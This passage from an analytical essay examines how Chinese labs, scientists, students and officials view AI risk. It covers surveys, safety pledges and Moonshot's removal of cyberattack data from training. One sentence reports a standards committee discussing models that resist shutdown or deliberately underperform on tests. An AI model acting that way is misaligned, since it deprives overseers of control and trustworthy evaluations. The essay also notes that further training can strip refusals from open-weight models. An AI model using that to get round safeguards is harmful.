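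The association mainly represents China abroad. Its name lists safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website for it, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. They see signs that the group behind the association may be influencing Xi Jinping's thinking, but concede that Beijing may support the association mostly to have a place in international talks. Guest's employer, an American policy institute, grew out of an effective altruist research group, so he has some interest in finding such influence.

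This route has influenced the companies mostly through pledges. In 2024 Zhipu signed an international pledge to set risk thresholds, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. An industry alliance guided by the ministry drew up a domestic version, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Several people its visitors met blamed American chip controls for leaving labs too little computing power for testing.

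### Is the Western path the right comparison?

Asking why effective altruism and rationalism had little influence in China can suggest that countries normally start worrying about AI through such movements. A Chinese scientist might reasonably reply that professors and party bodies there took up the subject without first going through a rationalist web forum. The Chinese state can also order companies to test their models, whereas a worried American researcher can usually only argue or resign.

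The path from these movements into Western labs still matters because it put people worried about AI risk inside the companies. They see unreleased models, can ask for chips to study them, and can tell the public when they think a company is taking too many risks. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over such concerns, and Jan Leike, who had seen how much compute his team received there, complained about it publicly. Andrew Yao can talk to ministers, but he doesn't decide what DeepSeek tests before a release. A company that treats safety as compliance has little reason to look for dangers that the rules don't cover, and Chinese regulators still focus on content.

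That advantage has had mixed results in the West. People who feared powerful AI helped start three of the companies now competing to build it, and OpenAI broke up Leike's team less than a year after announcing it. Chinese labs can create such jobs without a movement behind them, as ByteDance's Seed did for its alignment team in October 2026. Seed wanted ten researchers, at least half the number of people who worked in AI safety in China in 2023, by Lao Mein's rough estimate.

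## What Chinese researchers say about AI risk

A lab without a safety team can still employ people who worry about what they are building. There seems to be no published survey of employees at the Chinese frontier labs, but researchers have surveyed groups that overlap with lab staff, such as AI academics, conference authors, and students at the universities where the labs recruit.

### Surveys in China

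Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run two of the most useful surveys. Zeng and Sun describe one of them in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). They ran it from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They shared a link to 13 questions on the messaging app WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% came from people in AI, split almost evenly between scholars and developers. They defined "strong AI" as AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in every respect.

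When Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans, 68% of respondents said yes, but 77% said people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. These are compatible, and the founders of several Western labs have expressed similar views about their own work. People in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk and more optimistic about developing strong AI.

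The 68% figure is hard to interpret because a yes could mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Most respondents also thought strong AI was more than ten years away. The survey link spread partly through the contacts of people who study AI ethics, so it probably reached many people who already cared about the subject.

Zeng's group ran its other survey in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports the answers of 566 people. About 27% supported the pause, another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, 31% opposed the pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. Zeng had signed the letter,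 so the group had no obvious reason to play down support for it.

This is the closest thing to a survey of lab staff, because it gives separate results for people who work on large models. More than 24% of this group supported the pause and 45.71% opposed it, while 81.43% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society. The last two percentages fit a group of 70 people, or a multiple of 70. If there were only 70, each figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Some respondents probably worked at universities, and they answered before High-Flyer set up DeepSeek.

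Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited them through online forums restricted to current students and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each. They modelled many of their questions on American polls so they could compare the answers.

| Question | Students | American adults in earlier polls |
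|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Should the world pause large-scale AI for six months? | 35% agreed, 43% disagreed | 51% to 61% in favour |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agreed, 6% disagreed | 55% to 82% in favour |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
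| Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it at least somewhat likely |

The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction, and put AI that pursues the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities gave them a very similar list in 2023, although people often quote the students' ranking as evidence of Chinese complacency. The larger difference is in the last row of the table, but it is uncertain because the questions may not be comparable. Corvino and Li give the question as "How worried are you" but report the answers as agreement or disagreement, and the American figure measures how likely people thought the threat was.

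The students' answers also depended on how the question was asked. Few thought AI could threaten the human race, but when they had to choose the most concerning risk from AI, existential risk was the second most common choice. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27%.

Part of the gap between Zeng and Sun's 68% and the 17% of students in Corvino and Li's survey comes from the students' doubt that AI will ever surpass humans. Zeng and Sun's respondents could call strong AI dangerous without expecting anyone to build it, but only half the students thought AI would ever surpass humans. If 68% of that half had seen a danger, the total would have been 34%, still twice the actual figure. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the people surveyed, or the three years between the surveys.

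Students are a reasonable group to ask, since some of those who answered in 2024 may now work at DeepSeek or Moonshot. But they came from across two universities, and most were presumably not studying AI. In both surveys, the people closest to the technology were more sceptical. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to think it would surpass humans. Lab staff in 2024 may therefore have worried even less than the students, though they have also seen newer models.

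### Chinese respondents in international surveys

International surveys reach many more specialists, but few of them in China. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, carried out in the autumn of 2023, included a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe.

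The polls of students and the public suggest the opposite. The researchers educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and someone who expects powerful AI sooner may well expect both more good and more harm from it. But people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

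Survey results for "Asian" researchers also cover people from India, Iran, Japan and South Korea, and many researchers with Asian degrees live elsewhere. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, 49% of respondents were of Asian origin and 18% lived in Asia. Perhaps a third of the "Asian" researchers in such surveys work in Asia, and fewer than that in China.

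Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used the same 2019 survey, which 524 researchers answered, and reported separate results on a few questions for people with first degrees from China. These respondents rated the importance of reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 2.26 out of 3 on average. The average was 1.90 for people educated in the US, which isn't a statistically significant difference, and 1.59 for those educated in Europe. People educated in China also trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more. So few respondents worked in China that the paper excludes them from a comparison of trust in the US and Chinese militaries.

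*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, gives the lowest figure for concern. The team analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had published AI papers. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation.

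Respondents were asked for one worry, so the results don't show how many take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else. The related fears of alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were also separate categories. Adding these four to existential risk gives 12%, though this may count a few people twice.

About 8% of respondents who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers by gender and type of employer, among other things, but not by country. A breakdown by country wouldn't have helped much, because 3.4% of 300 is only about ten people. The survey was also only in English, which may have discouraged some Chinese researchers from responding.

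In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts ranked risks, and even fewer of them could have been lab employees from China. Only 17 gave Asia as their region, and nine worked at a frontier company anywhere.

### Why optimism doesn't measure concern

The best-known comparisons of Chinese and Western opinion ask people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, reported by The New York Times, 69% of people in China said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Two people who fear AI equally can answer this question differently if one expects much more good from it. Chinese people may expect more because they already use AI in shopping apps, hospitals and taxis, and because their incomes rose rapidly as new technology spread.

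It is better to ask about risk and benefit separately. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) did this with 60 people in China and 52 in Germany, using scales from −100% to +100%. For the statement that humans will no longer be able to control AI in ten years, the average risk score was +7% in China and +70% in Germany. The Chinese respondents also thought this less likely to happen. So the difference isn't always about benefits, and some Chinese respondents do seem less afraid. But 112 people can't represent two countries, and the study wasn't about AI researchers.

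Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a Chinese phrase that means "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). In English, "transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, while "frontier AI" means the most advanced models of the day. A question about frontier AI is likely to produce less alarm.

Chinese respondents may also hold back their opinions. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and WeChat accounts are tied to people's real identities. Corvino and Li worried most about the questions on government regulation and cooperation with the US, where the students' answers matched official policy. Extinction was a less political subject in 2024, so students had less reason to hide their opinion of it. Xi Jinping has since publicly warned about losing control of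 AI, so if a new survey found more concern, some of it might come from people repeating him.

The surveys that reached a useful number of researchers or students in China all date from 2024 or earlier, before DeepSeek released R1 and before AI agents became common in programming. They are a poor guide to what Chinese engineers think in late 2026.

### What researchers told Lambert

Lambert's 2026 conversations are more recent and included lab staff, but he could speak to only a few people at each company. He asked them about AI's effects on the economy, its long-term dangers, and how models should behave. In Interconnects he writes that far fewer Chinese researchers had sophisticated opinions on these subjects or wanted to influence them. The questions seemed to puzzle them, as if it were a "category error" to ask a model builder about society. One researcher answered with the writer Dan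 Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

Lambert first attributed this to humility and later to upbringing and education, though he still thinks humility can play a part. The difference matters because humble researchers might speak up once they had studied the subject, while those who had learned that such opinions are unwelcome might stay quiet even if they knew a lot.

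The 2023 survey is some evidence that people who build models in China do have opinions. About a quarter of those who worked on large models supported a pause and nearly half opposed it, so at most about three in ten took neither side. They answered an anonymous questionnaire in Chinese, while Lambert was a foreign visitor. One of the researchers he met also joked about AI's social effects. This person had thought of becoming a professor but said language models had already solved education, so no student would need to talk to a professor.

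The lab employee who replied to Lambert on Interconnects was more critical of Chinese engineering culture than he was. The employee argued that building superintelligence takes thinking about science, society, politics and morality together, but that such thinking is often overwhelmed by "a pure engineering mindset and also by power". The employee didn't say whose power, which could be that of managers, founders or the state. Readers also can't check that the writer works at a lab.

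Other readers supported different parts of Lambert's account. One wrote that Chinese universities offer much less general education than American ones, so engineers leave social and ethical questions to specialists. This reader said Chinese scholars debate these questions a great deal, but rarely with the people who build the models. A later reply called reluctance to speak boldly outside one's expertise "a humble virtue", which is close to the explanation Lambert had withdrawn.

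A Chinese professor gave a similar account in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews about whether AI could enormously speed up its own progress. The professor said that people on the social network Weibo didn't think this was possible, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". But several interviewees from Germany and Britain described similar doubts among Europeans, and one contrasted these with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley. If they are right, the Bay Area is unusual, and Chinese researchers think more or less like engineers elsewhere.

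A journalist covering an AI conference in Beijing for *WIRED* found sessions on self-improving models. The article is headlined *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*.

### Senior scientists

The experts who express alarm in public are mostly professors and heads of state-backed institutes. In April 2026 Zeng joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders and the policy scholar Xue Lan. According to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out a catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. Zeng had already argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry", so state media are evidently willing to publish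 some kinds of worry about AI.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three others in more detail. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain and wondered whether they would be angels or devils. He signed the 2023 pause letter but later said it was better to strengthen defences than to blunt a spear for being too sharp. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of crude ones.

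The essay gives a good reason to take such statements seriously. Most come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they can't be mainly an effort to reassure foreigners. Some experts may still want to look farsighted, and Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems. How these experts spend their budgets is more revealing. Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best testing for dangerous abilities, while Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

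MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more warnings. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to agree on limits to AI, so it looked for statements that make an agreement seem possible. In September 2026 the committee that sets China's AI security standards discussed reports of models that resist being switched off or deliberately do badly on tests. In July, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". All the warnings come from officials, state bodies, professors and policy specialists, and none from a founder or employee of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or ByteDance. They show that the subject is respectable in China, but they are weak evidence of opinion inside the labs.

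### A staff letter and a training decision

Western lab employees have made their concerns more visible by acting together. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It isn't clear whether anyone at a Chinese lab signed it.

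Even if nobody at a Chinese lab signed the petition, that would be weak evidence that they are indifferent to AI risk. An engineer in Beijing who petitions the American government takes a much greater risk than one in San Francisco, especially now that officials decide whether some researchers may travel. The 2023 letter was easier to sign because it was addressed to AI labs everywhere, and both Zeng and Huang signed it. The petition's 1,100 signatures also don't show what most Western staff think, since OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees.

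Chinese technology workers have also organized, but over their working hours, and the 996.ICU campaigners could point to existing law. Employees of Chinese labs don't seem to have run a comparable campaign about the dangers of AI, which would mean asking for a change in national policy.

Companies can also act on risk without public debate among their staff. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to Constantin's report for The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still much better at hacking.

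Removing data makes particular sense for a company that releases its weights. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for attackers and block their accounts. Moonshot can't do that once people have downloaded the model, and a little more training can undo its refusals. Teaching the model something it never learned takes more work, although a determined attacker could do it.

Moonshot's decision is better evidence of concern than a signed pledge, because it made the model less capable in a market where customers compare scores. But it addressed the misuse of AI rather than the loss of control that Zeng and Yao warn about. The company may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators in China or abroad, and nobody outside the company knows whether its researchers proposed the change.
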